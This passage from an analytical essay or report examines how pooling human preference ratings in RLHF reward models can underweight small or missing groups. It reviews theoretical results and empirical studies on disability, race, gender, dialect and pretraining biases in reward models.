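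That influence depends on which other replies the developer includes, and a reply's rank is a crude measure of how much someone would suffer from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences. For example, a rater who thinks A is second best can rank it last to help B.

They also prove that the scores rank replies by average welfare if disagreement about each reply follows the same random pattern. That might hold for differences of taste in poems. It fails when one reply harms a particular group and the others don't, which is the case that matters here. They show that without such a condition, no method can always recover the order of average welfare from comparisons alone, however many it has.

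Pairwise comparisons can even hide the existence of groups. Suppose half the raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The raters split evenly on every pair, and B is a natural compromise. If half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, the raters still split evenly on every pair, but A is the compromise. A Bradley–Terry model gives all three replies the same score in both cases. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) makes the same point with six competing language models. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, developers need rankings of three or more replies to identify hidden types of rater. A developer that collects only pairwise comparisons and doesn't record who made them can't expect to work out later which groups were in its pool.

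### One score for groups that disagree

Even when no group is missing from the rater pool, a single reward model combines everyone's preferences into one set of scores. It learns a weighted average of the groups' preferences, so it can't match any group whose preferences differ from that average. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) includes a theorem about this, which it calls an impossibility result. In Geneva, combined support was 67 percent, but it was 85 percent among women and 43 percent among men.

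Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the mismatch for a group is at least proportional to the share of feedback that comes from everyone else, multiplied by a measure of how distinctive the group's preferences are. They prove a similar bound for the AI system that the developer trains on the scores. The minimum mismatch for a group that supplies 10 percent of the feedback is therefore nine tenths of what it would be if the group supplied none. A small group may gain very little from joining the pool if the developer still trains one reward model and gives everyone equal weight.

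In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result about prediction. When raters come from groups with different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of data or computing power can remove, and this error is larger when the groups differ more. Like Brodkey and colleagues, they assume every group has some minimum share of the data, in their case on every prompt.

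"Impossibility" is a strong word for these results, which show that one set of scores can't be ideal for every group, but not that it serves any group badly. Both papers propose using several reward models instead of one. That makes sense when people can receive different replies, for instance if some like short answers and others like long ones. But Geneva needed a single rule about who could vote, so separate scores for men and women would have described the conflict more accurately without resolving it.

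### How much welfare a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how bad the result can be for people on average. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average welfare, while a distortion of 4 means it might deliver only a quarter of that.

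In their model each person's welfare from a reply lies between 0 and 1, and people choose between replies by the Bradley–Terry formula. A number β measures how reliably they choose the reply that is better for them. At β = 5, someone who gets 1 from one reply and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time. If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

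(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

At β = 5 this bound is about 2.5. RLHF does not achieve it, but an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does. That method looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that if nothing limits how far the system can move from its earlier behavior, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the bound, or about 6.4, but they do not show that it ever gets that high.

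The proof uses a small minority with high stakes. Suppose just under 5 percent of people get a welfare of 1 from reply A and nothing from any other reply, while everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.02 from each of the others. At β = 5, the minority almost always choose A, which exactly offsets the majority's slight tendency to choose against it, and every pair of replies splits evenly. The comparisons therefore don't show that A gives people about two and a half times as much welfare on average as any other reply.

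Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when the developer also limits how far the system can move. In their example, RLHF settles on a reply that only a tiny minority likes, and the large majority loses out. So the distortion doesn't always work against small groups.

A follow-up study, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favorable to RLHF. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the replies that raters compare and the replies the system would write before RLHF. Without that mismatch, and with a cap on extreme scores, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. In their summary for general readers, the researchers conclude that RLHF does not usually break down just because users have diverse preferences.

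All these bounds assume that the raters are a random sample of the people whose welfare counts, so they don't apply when a group is missing. Suppose 5 percent of people get 1 from A and nothing from B, while the other 95 percent get nothing from A and 0.001 from B. With everyone in the sample and β = 5, A wins about 52 percent of comparisons, because the majority barely cares and chooses almost at random. Without the 5 percent, B wins just over 50 percent. The system then chooses B, which gives people about one fiftieth of the average welfare that A would have given them, and that fraction approaches zero as the majority's preference gets weaker.

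In this case, adding a small group at equal weight fully repairs the damage. In the example with 90 raters and ten affected people, it had no effect because the 90 cared enough to choose consistently. The mathematical case for including a small affected group is therefore strongest on questions where most other people are nearly indifferent.

### Learning from other questions

Gölz and colleagues analyze each prompt separately and set aside how a model might learn about one prompt from answers to similar ones. Real reward models depend heavily on this kind of learning. If a single rater judges a pair, the count is one to zero, and the log odds are infinite. A reward model can give that pair a sensible score only by using what it learned from similar pairs.

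Borrowing could help a missing group. Suppose no rater uses a wheelchair, but some are deaf and consistently reject jokes that mock deaf people. The reward model may learn to give mockery of disabled people a low score, and so rank reply A below reply B even though seven out of ten raters preferred A. It could instead learn from those seven raters to give such mockery a high score, and so score jokes that mock deaf people highly too.

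In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) formalize the helpful kind of borrowing between groups. They treat each group's preferences as a mixture of traits that all the groups share. Everyone's ratings help the developer learn these traits, which makes the scores for a small group more accurate. The developer still needs the group's own ratings to find its mixture, so a group that is entirely missing gets only part of the benefit.

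Borrowing can also lead a reward model to rank one reply above another even when every rater prefers the second, which simple vote counting could never do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues, which shows that Bradley–Terry fitting can produce this error in models that score replies by adding up a fixed set of features. Such a model can't adjust one reply's score without affecting others that share its features. Including affected people in the pool therefore doesn't guarantee that the scores will reflect what they said.

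The theorems do not show how often this happens in practice. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a popular open reward model could predict how a population would divide over 150 pairs of replies. For each pair, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each reply. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer and at 0.57 on prompts with several acceptable answers. The comparison is rough because the three people guessed the population's preferences and nobody surveyed it. They could easily have missed the views of any group that none of them belonged to.

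## Experiments comparing the judgments of affected and unaffected raters

Excluding a group from a rater pool changes the reward model only if its members would have answered differently from the raters who were included. Researchers can test for such differences by having affected and unaffected people rate the same material. Much of this work grew out of efforts to moderate online abuse, so it uses social media comments more often than AI replies, and it asks raters to score single items more often than to choose between two.

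### Comments aimed at disabled people

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 short comments, mostly from Twitter and Reddit. They classed 175 as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people, and kept the other 25 as a check. They recruited 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people in the United States through Prolific, and each person rated up to ten comments for toxicity and ableism on ten-point scales. Four language models and three toxicity classifiers, which platforms use to flag abusive text, scored the same comments.

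| Who scored the comments | Average toxicity, ableist comments | Average toxicity, other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 |
| Language models | 5.32 to 6.91 | 1.92 to 3.06 |
| Toxicity classifiers | 3.34 to 4.03 | 1.34 to 2.21 |

Disabled raters scored the ableist comments about one point higher than non-disabled raters did, or roughly half a standard deviation. The two groups scored the other comments almost identically, so disabled raters were not harsher in general.

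Both groups also rated the ableist comments far higher than the rest. If an AI system had written one ableist reply and one that wasn't, both groups would usually have preferred the same one, and a reward model trained on either group's ratings would have learned much the same thing. The one-point gap matters more when two replies have similar ratings, or when a company sets a cutoff. A platform that removed comments with an average rating above 6.5 would remove the typical ableist comment if disabled people rated it, but not if non-disabled people did.

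The way the researchers found the comments probably widened the gap. They searched for posts in which disabled people had called something ableist or offensive, so disabled people had already objected to much of the material. The two groups might disagree less about a random sample of remarks about disability.

The classifiers' low averages are hard to interpret because a score from Perspective, Google's classifier, estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, not how bad it is. It is fairer to compare how the systems and disabled raters ranked the comments. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the classifiers scored 0.36 to 0.57 and the language models 0.36 to 0.51. The language models' averages were much closer to disabled people's, but the models were no better than the classifiers at identifying which comments disabled people minded most.

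Language models recognized open hatred well but were worse at recognizing prejudice that sounds friendly. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average ableism score of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Some models also made the opposite mistake. When a comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, disabled raters gave it 1.33 and Claude gave it 6.6. A moderation system that made this mistake could remove disabled people's own posts about prejudice.

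The raters' explanations show better than the averages what non-disabled people might miss. One disabled rater wrote that most disabled people don't want encouragement for doing ordinary things, such as grocery shopping. In the party speech example, reply B has strangers congratulating a woman in a wheelchair on buying milk, and the joke depends on how irritating such encouragement is. Raters who have never come across this irritation may not see what is funny, which could be one reason seven out of ten chose reply A. The study can't confirm this, because it pooled people with very different disabilities. Of the 130, 49 had a mobility impairment and 75 reported conditions such as attention deficit, and many had more than one disability.

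### Disagreement among disabled raters

Disabled people in different countries can disagree about a remark more than disabled and non-disabled Americans do on average. *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) compared how 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India rated 100 of the comments.

The Indian raters gave higher scores overall. On average, they rated the ableist comments 6.97 for ableism, while the Americans rated them 6.47. But the gap was wider for harmless comments, 2.43 against 1.12, so part of the difference may only reflect how people used the scale. The differences over particular comments are more informative.

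| Comment | Ableism score, India | Ableism score, United States |
|---|---|---|
| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.56 | 9.11 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.13 | 0.67 |
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.63 | 5.28 |

Only three to five people rated each comment, so any single average is unreliable, and the second and third rows are among the most striking cases. Still, the explanations follow a pattern in which American raters often heard condescension in praise and health advice, while Indian raters gave more weight to what the speaker meant. Several Indian raters took a suggestion to lose weight as sensible advice. American raters found the remark about a partner rude to anyone, disabled or not, but one Indian rater said it could make a disabled person wonder whether a partner stayed out of pity.

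A developer who hired disabled raters only in the United States might therefore train a system to avoid remarks that many disabled Indians welcome and to miss some that hurt them. It is less clear what the developer should do about the praise. Phutane and Vashistha treat the Indian raters' scores as correct when they grade AI models, but they also write that these raters overlooked the condescending tone of some comments. That criticism makes sense only if affected people's judgments don't define the harm, and then someone else has to decide when affected people have missed a harm to themselves.

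The same study tested four American and four Indian language models. The American models gave ableist comments an average ableism score of 8.56, well above the Indian raters' average, and the Indian models gave an average of 6.10, somewhat below it. Such findings go out of date quickly. Google's Gemini gave the lowest ableism scores of the four American models in the first study and the highest in the second, which used a newer version.

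The American models were also more lenient when the comments were in Hindi, while Indian raters scored the two languages about the same. For "What is wrong with you?" the American models' average toxicity score fell from 8.32 in English to 3.17 in Hindi, although the Hindi version, which asks what someone's trouble is, may be milder. Hindi has casual and formal words for "you", and raters used them to guess who was speaking. They took a casual question about getting better glasses as a friend's concern, and the formal version as an intrusion. Most of the models that reacted to the difference in wording wrongly treated casual speech as a sign of disrespect at least some of the time.

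People who share a condition can also disagree about what insults them. In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues (2025) trained six people to label sentences about autism. Four were neurodivergent, a term that covers autism, attention deficit and similar conditions. At first the raters agreed less often than chance would predict. They reached moderate agreement after several rounds of discussion and changes to the labels.

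Some of that progress may have come from simplifying the labels. The first scheme separated implicit from explicit prejudice, while a later one recorded only whether a sentence was anti-autistic. Two people who disagree about whether a sentence is implicitly or explicitly hostile will agree once both labels become "anti-autistic", without either changing their mind.

A later study, *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026), had two autistic adults independently label 100 sentences from Reddit. They disagreed on 52, about as often as if they had tossed coins. They then discussed those sentences and agreed on labels, which tended to be the opposite of those given by language models. Two people can't represent autistic adults in general, but if the researchers had recruited only one, they could not have seen that about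 half of that person's labels were open to dispute.

### Race, sex and politics

Earlier studies compared raters by race, sexuality and belief. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compared two "specialized rater pools" in the United States, one of African Americans and one of LGBTQ people, with a control pool that excluded both groups. Separate pools make differences easier to detect than ordinary rating, which mixes everyone together. According to *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023), some groups in this study, such as LGBTQ people, tended to judge attacks on their own group as more toxic.

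Raters' beliefs, as well as their identities, affect their judgments. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies in which raters answered questions about their politics and their views on race. Raters who were conservative or scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A pool with the right racial balance could therefore still produce skewed ratings if, for example, its white members were unusually conservative or liberal.

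Of these experiments, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to AI training. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate how a language model without safety filters replied to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

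Men rated the replies 18 percent less toxic than women did, and about 21 percent less stereotyped. Black participants rated them 44 percent higher than white participants did for emotional awareness, and conservatives rated them about 27 percent higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings and most likely refer to odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If a woman had a 50 percent chance of rating a reply above a given point on the toxicity scale, a similar man would have had about a 45 percent chance.

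Sex was the only characteristic Ali and colleagues examined that clearly affected ratings of toxicity and stereotyping, the two scales closest to harm. Since every prompt was about gender, this fits the idea that people notice harm to their own group more readily. But without prompts on other subjects, the researchers couldn't check whether race would have mattered more for prompts about race.

They also tested whether such differences appear in models trained on the ratings. They trained separate copies of seven fairly small language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, using direct preference optimization, a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model.

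| Ratings used for training | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | 3.5 points less toxic |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | 4.9 points more emotionally aware |
| White participants' instead of Black participants' | 4.6 points more emotionally aware |

The models' behavior differed by a few percentage points, as scored by another language model, GPT-4o mini. This difference doesn't show that white participants gave better feedback. GPT-4o mini agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but its scores reflect its own standard of emotional awareness, and Black participants might have preferred the model trained on their ratings.

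How ratings were combined affected toxicity more than whether they came from men or women. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by about 24 points, while training on the majority's verdict cut it by about 16. Training only on replies that all raters had scored alike cut it by about 4, but this is weak evidence against seeking consensus, because raters differed on about 85 percent of replies, which left little data to train on. Still, a developer who recruits a balanced pool and then keeps only majority verdicts could lose more than the balance gained.

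### Group averages and individual raters

Other research finds almost no difference between groups. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, collected more than 23,000 judgments from 550 people on 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to book a cheap trip to Iceland with five minutes to decide and no time spent checking savings. Women chose the more empathetic of two actions 41 percent of the time and men 43 percent. Both chose the more assertive action 49 percent of the time. Differences by nationality and age were also mostly small.

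This is good evidence that sex, age and nationality don't affect every judgment. But booking a trip to Iceland doesn't harm women more than men, or old people more than young people, so even someone who thinks affected people notice more harm wouldn't expect their judgments to differ. The published breakdown doesn't cover race, disability or politics, and most of the raters came from the United States and Britain.

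Averages over many dilemmas can also hide disagreement. If men advised confronting the boss only in one half of the dilemmas and women only in the other half, both groups would average 50 percent without ever agreeing. The researchers were comparing people with AI models, and ten raters per dilemma were too few to compare groups on any single dilemma.

A more general objection is that categories predict individuals poorly. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each of its members. Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much group membership adds, using 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people in the United States. They compared three ways of predicting a rater's answers:

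- from that person's other ratings
- from those ratings plus the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation
- from those ratings plus a group to which the computer had assigned the person at random

Real groups did no better than random ones. For women, the three methods scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy.

Group information could not easily help in this test, because the model already had about 17 ratings per person to learn from, and those would reflect any influence of the person's sex or age. The comments were also a general mix of online abuse. Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to help more when the comments are about the raters' own groups.

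A category can determine what a reward model learns even if it is nearly useless for predicting one person's choice. Suppose 55 percent of women and 45 percent of men prefer reply B to reply A. Someone who guessed each person's choice from their sex would be right only 55 percent of the time. Yet a reward model trained on men's ratings would rank A first, while one trained on women's ratings would rank B first. The ecological fallacy is a good reason not to treat one wheelchair user as a spokesperson for the rest, but it does not justify a rater pool with no wheelchair users.

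### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some disagreement between raters is noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't express a real preference. They looked for people who had scored the same or very similar material more than once. One participant in PRISM scored the same polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. For pairs of requests with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in about one in six comparisons.

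The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated harm about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Dropping the highly inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a request harmful in 18.6 percent of cases.

A comparison of affected and unaffected raters could therefore mistake carelessness for a difference in values, especially with only a few people per item. But purely random errors would mostly cancel out, and these errors leaned toward leniency. The scale may be one reason, because someone who gives almost every request 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

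They also found that demographics, political views and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency, which suggests that raters can be screened for consistency without excluding a group. OpenAI's test for InstructGPT compared candidates' answers with those of its researchers, so it could penalize people for having a different view. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones avoids that problem.

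Noise from careless raters can also hide a real difference between groups, and more noise hides more of it. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another object to a reply, but a fifth of each group answers at random, the measured figures will be 58 and 42 percent.

### Asking raters to draw on their experience

Táíwò complained that people often ask someone from the right category who lacks the relevant experience. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, October 2026) describes a procedure called AXLE that tries to draw on the experience directly. A rater reads a short story about a public dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants. A language model then asks about the rater's own connection to the subject, usually over five turns, and writes a summary in the first person. The rater can consult this summary while judging ten posts.

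The study had 104 participants and 30 posts about immigration, religion, and gender and sexuality. The researchers wrote the posts to be ambiguous, so that people with direct experience would plausibly read them differently from people without it. According to Prolific's records, half of the participants had relevant experience, such as having migrated. In each half, some people went through AXLE and others rated the posts without it.

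Relevant experience, as Prolific recorded it, made no measurable difference to how harmful people found the posts. AXLE raised harm ratings, which averaged 3.12 on a five-point scale with it and 2.78 without it. The increase was 0.40 points among people without the recorded experience and 0.28 among those with it, a small difference for a study of this size.

AXLE changed people's reasons more than their scores. In written explanations from 24 of the participants, those without the recorded experience drew on their own lives in 10 percent of cases normally and 48 percent after AXLE. For those with it, the figures were 37 and 57 percent. People often drew on experiences that nobody had screened for. For example, some straight men judging posts about gender wrote about class or the region where they grew up.

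AXLE may have helped outsiders to see a harm, or they may only have responded to the prompting. People who have just spent ten extra minutes on a contested subject may guess that the researchers expect them to find the posts harmful. Munir and colleagues argue that compliance alone would have made raters agree more, whereas agreement fell. This is some evidence against compliance, but ratings would also spread out if only some people complied. Part of the spread may be arithmetic, because moving ratings from a fuller category to a sparser one makes the distribution more even. The share of "not harmful" ratings fell from 23 to 17 percent, while the share of "clearly harmful" ones rose from about 10 to 17 percent.

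The posts about gender are better evidence of real reflection. AXLE barely changed their average harm rating but made the individual ratings more varied, so some people must have become more lenient. A few participants used their own background to argue that a post was harmless, which simple compliance would not produce.

Even if the reflection was real, it doesn't show that outsiders came to see what affected people see, because the two groups' harm ratings hadn't differed measurably to begin with. A stronger test would start with posts that affected people rate as more harmful than outsiders do, and check whether AXLE raises outsiders' ratings of those posts in particular. It would also give the comparison group an equally long conversation about the same dispute, but without questions about the participants' own lives.

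The lack of a gap is weak evidence against recruiting raters by category. With 52 people in each group, a study would miss a difference of half a standard deviation more than a quarter of the time. The categories were also crude, since a record of migration covers both a refugee and a banker whose employer transferred them to Toronto.

### When group membership matters

Group membership seems to matter most when the material is about the group and the harm is easy to miss. Disabled raters differed from others on ableist comments but hardly at all on harmless ones. Recognizing open hatred doesn't require special knowledge, since disabled Indians and disabled Americans both condemned the comment that called disabled people defective. Praise, advice and jokes are more likely to divide people, because their meaning depends on what someone has heard before and from whom. Developers should therefore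 take raters' group membership seriously for material such as a joke about a wheelchair, though they can probably ignore it for questions about flash sales.

Useful rater groups are often narrower than the categories on demographic forms. The category "disabled" was too broad to predict what people in two countries would think of a compliment, and two autistic adults disagreed about roughly half of the sentences they read. Recruiting several people with the same condition but different circumstances would at least reveal such disagreements. All these studies relied on people whom researchers could recruit and question, so they provide no evidence about how current prisoners, for instance, would differ from other raters.

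The average gaps are modest, and a small group has little effect on an average. About one person in six has a significant disability. If disabled raters were added in that proportion to a pool that had none, the rating of the typical ableist comment in the first study would rise from 6.01 to about 6.19 on the ten-point scale, which would change few decisions. Women are half the population, so adding them proportionally to an all-male pool would have three times the effect if the gap were the same size.

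The gap can be several points for particular remarks, and those are the cases a developer can learn from. To find them, the developer has to examine affected people's ratings separately for each item before combining them with everyone else's. It also needs enough ratings of each item to rule out carelessness as the cause of a gap. A few dozen wheelchair users who each judged the same twenty jokes and explained their answers would be more useful for this than a thousand who each judged one.

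## What trained reward models and user ratings have been found to favor

Even a large difference between two groups' ratings can disappear before it affects an AI system, because the developer combines the ratings and the reward model generalizes from them. Researchers can check how much of the difference remains by testing trained reward models. Anyone can download an open one, give it a prompt and a reply, and read the score. Companies keep their reward models private, so the evidence comes from fairly small open ones.

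### Whose survey answers score highest

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to a question as if it were a chatbot's reply, and Elle converted the scores to shares with the same exponential formula that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Elle then compared these shares with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and region, on a scale from 0 (as far apart as possible) to 1 (identical).

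The seven reward models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. This is surprising if reward models copy their raters' opinions, since most raters in the early pools with published demographics had degrees. But those raters worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Elle did not trace who had rated the data behind these seven models.

The size of the match depended more on the reward model than on the group. When Elle repeated the test with PRISM participants, the match with all participants combined was 0.93 for one model and 0.73 for another. The models still ranked the groups in the survey data in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. That correlation was 0.42 among the education groups alone, so the finding about education is less secure than the overall pattern.

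The method may also favor groups whose members disagree with each other. If a reward model gives two answers nearly equal scores, say 0.2 apart, the formula assigns them 55 and 45 percent. That closely matches any group that splits 55–45 and poorly matches a group that splits 90–10 either way. A reward model that barely distinguishes between political answers would therefore seem to share the views of the most divided groups. Consistent with this, some groups with more extreme political ideologies were among the worse matches. Part of Elle's result could come from nearly equal scores rather than a lean toward anyone's opinions.

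Elle also used a stereotype test in which each question describes two people and asks which of them did something. Sometimes the right answer is that nobody can tell. The reward models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women and Hispanic people. This weakness could affect how a reward model scores the joke about the man who can't get up, but the test doesn't show where the weakness came from.

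### Agreement with users from different groups

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used choices that people had made in conversation with AI systems instead of survey answers, which are rather artificial for a reward model to score. PRISM's participants had scored several replies to their own messages, so the researchers could tell which of any two replies a person preferred. They counted how often each of nine reward models gave the higher score to the same reply. For each trait, they then calculated the gap in agreement rates between the best-matched and worst-matched groups.

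| Trait | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 points | 16.1 points |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |

These gaps suggest that a system trained on one of these reward models would suit some groups' tastes better than others'. The religion gaps are the easiest to misread, because the gap between the best and worst of many groups tends to be wide when some of the groups are tiny, and PRISM had only five Hindu participants. For one reward model, a 10-point religion gap was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The ethnicity gaps were smaller but statistically significant for all nine models.

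PRISM's participants also chose their own topics, so different groups rated different conversations. If one group asked more often about subjects on which all the replies were similar, a reward model's scores would match that group's ratings less often, even if the model had no bias against the group's values. Careless rating would also lower the match, since no reward model can predict random choices. Having every group rate the same replies would remove the first problem.

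Li and colleagues' other test did use the same questions for every group. Language models such as GPT-4o answered controversial questions as a member of each group, and reward models scored the answers. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.33, compared with −7.08 for those written as a Muslim and −7.23 for those written as a Buddhist. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.9 between two replies means raters should prefer the higher-scoring one about 71 percent of the time. Answers written as a non-binary person scored about half a point below those written as a man or a woman.

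But a language model wrote these answers while impersonating Muslims, Buddhists and non-binary people. Its imitations may be vague or stereotyped, and the reward model may score them lower for that. The result is better evidence of how reward models score imitations of a group than of how they score its members' opinions.

Li and colleagues suggest that uneven pools of raters and users caused these patterns. They attribute the higher scores for North American and European perspectives to those regions' greater access to AI tools, and the fairly high scores for Asian perspectives to the many raters who work in Asia. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results and had no records of who rated the data behind the nine models. An explanation that can cite users in one region and paid raters in another would also fit many other patterns.

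### Scores for African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tests whether 17 reward models handle it as well as White Mainstream English, the variety Americans often call standard. The researchers took prompts that each had a better and a worse reply and used a set of rules to translate the prompts and replies into African American Language. They then checked whether each reward model still scored the better reply higher.

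All 17 models were less accurate after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that gave out a number. When the prompt was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the reply with the number higher. Someone who writes this way could get a less safe system even if no rater objected to the dialect.

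The researchers then compared scores for matching texts in the two varieties. On the translated material, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations. The models also scored mainstream replies higher when the prompt was in African American Language, so a system trained with these reward models would tend to answer such prompts in mainstream English.

The results were much less consistent for text that people had written. This text consisted of social media posts and transcribed speech in African American Language, each paired with a mainstream version by a human translator. Six models favored the mainstream version, nine favored the African American Language version, and two showed no clear difference. The translation rules sometimes produce odd spellings, such as "uploat" for "upload", and some of the models may have been penalizing those. But the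 human-written texts had no prompt and were unlike chatbot replies, so scoring them was a strange task for a reward model. It is well established that accuracy drops on text translated by the rules, but not that reward models penalize the dialect in general.

*Rejected Dialects* gives a partial explanation: preference datasets contain little text in African American Language. This is a different problem from a shortage of Black raters. Even if every rater spoke the dialect, the reward model would be just as poorly trained on it if they only compared replies in mainstream English. A developer could fix this by including the dialect in the prompts and replies, without hiring anyone new, although speakers of the dialect would be the best judges of whether the new text sounded natural.

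### Whether raters or pretraining cause the bias

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, and what that model absorbed in pretraining, when it learned to predict text, may affect the reward model's scores even before it is trained on any ratings.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the clearest evidence that a reward model's preferences come partly from the language model it is built on. They had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten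 leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before they were trained as reward models.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models, changing the base model but keeping the ratings and training method the same. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. It took around 100,000 comparisons or more to narrow it substantially, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

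Both reward models were trained on the same people's ratings, so the raters can't explain why the models differ. Someone auditing only the finished Llama model might have attributed its preference for freedom to individualistic raters. However, one-word answers are very different from advice about a dismissal or a joke, and the base models in the training experiments were small.

Preference data can also matter when the base model stays the same. Li and colleagues compared two reward models built on the same base. One had gaps of 14.9 points between religions and 8.1 points between locations, while the other had gaps of 9.9 and 5.1 points. But the two datasets differed in many ways besides who rated them, including the prompts and replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the raters' influence.

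*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, June 2026) makes a stronger claim for pretraining. In the study, four open language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters labeled social media posts and comments for harms such as hate speech and offensiveness. None was a reward model. When a model chose a label that no human rater had given, the researchers called it a ghost prediction. They summarized each model's ghost predictions as three numbers, did the same for each rater's mismatches with the model, and found the quarter of raters whose numbers were most similar to the model's.

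If a group were no closer to the model than anyone else, about 25 percent of its members should fall in that quarter. When the researchers built the models' profiles from three other datasets, the figure for the ten groups they compared ranged from about 21 or 22 percent among men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa to 28 or 29 percent among women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The young African men were the largest group in the rater pool, with 169 members. Lai and colleagues conclude that adding more raters from a group won't by itself bring models closer to it, and they suggest that the bias lies in the pretraining text.

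The size of the group doesn't support that conclusion. The 169 men rated the comments used to test the models, and nothing indicates that they helped train the models. A model could differ from them because people like them were missing from the pools used to train it. To show that having many members in a rater pool doesn't help a group, the researchers would have had to train a model on the men's ratings and find that it still differed from them.

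The shortfall is also small. About 36 of the 169 men fell in the closest quarter, compared with 42 in an even split, and chance could easily produce a difference of six people in one group out of ten. Lai and colleagues checked that the similarity scores as a whole differed from random ones, but this doesn't show that the result for one group is reliable. Young women from the same region were close to average, at 23 or 24 percent. When the researchers built the profiles from the same dataset that the men had rated, the men were the least similar group for only two of the four models.

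Lai and colleagues point out that the four models gave almost identical results even though they came from two companies. Similar pretraining text could explain this, but so could similar gaps in the companies' later training. Three numbers may also be too crude a summary to tell the models apart. Pretraining is still a reasonable guess about the cause.

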